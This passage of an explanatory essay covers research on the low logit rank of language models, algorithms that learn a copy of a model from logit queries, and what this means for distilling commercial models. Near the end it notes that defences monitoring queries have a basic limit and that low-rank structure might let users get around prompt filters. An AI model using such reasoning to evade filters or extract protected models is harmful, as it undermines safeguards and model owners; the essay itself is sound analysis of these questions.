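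Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. The likely continuations of a recipe and of a legal contract hardly overlap, so neither one's row helps to build the other's. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that this happens for almost any sample of histories.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), replaced the probabilities with logits. The logit of a token (a word or part of a word) is the logarithm of its probability, minus the average of these logarithms over all tokens. The table in this paper has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the text h followed by f. The *logit rank* is the rank of this table.

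Taking logarithms can greatly reduce the rank. Suppose a model produces 20 random bits and then repeats them, getting each bit right with probability 99%. The table of probabilities for the second half has rank 2²⁰, or about a million, because each first half makes a different second half most likely. But the logit of each repeated bit depends on only one of the original bits, so the logit rank is 20.

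Golowich and colleagues measured tables from OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The best approximation of a given rank keeps the table's largest *singular values*, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. The i-th singular value fell roughly like i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most models. The value ½ is a threshold because the squared error left after keeping r singular values is the sum of i^(−2α) over all i > r. If α is above ½, this sum converges, so a fixed rank is enough for a given relative error, however large the table becomes. Below ½, the rank must grow in proportion to the table.

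OLMo-7b is only slightly above the threshold, at 0.536. An untrained OLMo-1b is below it, at about 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone. The exponent hardly changed on smaller parts of the same tables, which suggests it would also hold for larger ones. Nobody can check the full table, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the text.

### What Golowich and colleagues proved

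A model with logit rank at most R is equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent network whose state x is a list of R numbers. At each step, one matrix turns x into logits for the next token, and after the model draws a token, a matrix that depends on that token updates x. Logit rank 2 is enough to encode noisy parities, so these models are also hard to learn from random texts.

The learner therefore makes *logit queries*, which return the logits of all possible next tokens after any text it chooses. Logits give more information than a sampled completion, and the extra information matters when an algorithm combines rows of logits. For example, two models might give the same pair of tokens the logits (100, 0) and (100, 50). Both produce the first token almost every time, so no realistic number of samples would distinguish them. But if the algorithm divides these logits by 100 in its weighted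 sum, the second token's probability becomes 27% in one case and 38% in the other.

Relative entropy no longer gives a convex problem once the rows contain logits, so the later paper's algorithm instead solves a linear program that chooses bounded coefficients for all positions of the text at once. The algorithm also chooses its futures as it runs. It checks the copy on fresh texts, and whenever it finds a future on which the copy is wrong, it adds that future to its table and starts again. Each added future gives a new direction in an R-dimensional space, so this happens only about R times per position, up to logarithmic factors. L* uses counterexamples to add suffixes to its table in much the same way.

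The theorem also covers models whose logit rank is only approximately low. Let ε₀ be the average error of the best rank-R approximation. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a copy whose total variation distance from the source is polynomial in ε₀, R, A and T. It builds its queries by joining pieces of ordinary texts from the model, with arbitrary tokens at the ends of the pieces, so the approximation only has to hold on average over such texts. This reduces the problem that made binary search fail on juntas, where the queries could be nothing like the data. Liu and Moitra's algorithm, by contrast, may query texts that are exponentially unlikely under the model.

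### How close the theorem is to real models

The theorem requires a much better approximation than real models provide. The error must be at most 1/Rᶜ, for a sufficiently large constant c. In OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the average error fell only like 1/R^0.1 for ranks from 5 to 500. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank, and reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 10²⁰ times the rank. They consider their result the first complete learning guarantee for a class that plausibly captures modern language models. That is a reasonable description of the structure, but the theorem doesn't cover OLMo2-1b, because the model's measured error falls too slowly.

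The number of queries is also far from practical. For a source that fits the low-rank assumption closely enough, their bound grows like

T¹³ · R⁴ · A / ε⁴

ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the final error. For texts of 100 tokens, rank 100, an alphabet of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁴³. Real cases may need far fewer, since the bound covers the worst one. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a small model trained on children's stories, produced a rank-4,000 copy that writes more or less readable text. In one of its sentences, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

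Defences that only monitor queries have a basic limit, because in a model of approximately low logit rank, the answers to some prompts contain information about the answers to others. Golowich and colleagues warn that this might let users get around prompt filters.

### Theorems and the distillation of commercial models

In practice, people usually distil a language model by training a student on text sampled from it. When they choose the prompts, each sampled answer is the result of a conditional query, so they have the same access as Liu and Moitra's learner. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, because real models don't have low rank in the required sense and ordinary training doesn't use the theorem's algorithm.

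The theory can't settle the 2026 dispute over distilling commercial models. The cryptographic lower bounds show that some networks can't be copied efficiently, but they give a model's owner little protection, because a student can miss a keyed function completely and still match the source on almost everything that customers ask. The positive theorems don't show that commercial models can be copied efficiently either, since they cover structured classes and their bounds are extremely large.

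A competitor may also want much less than the theorems guarantee. A copy that is close to the source in total variation has to reproduce every common kind of text in the right proportions, including the source's mistakes. A company that wants a student model to write good computer code doesn't need most of this, and it can combine the sampled answers with public data and its own training methods. None of the theorems estimates how many sampled answers such a student needs, or how much of its ability would come from them.
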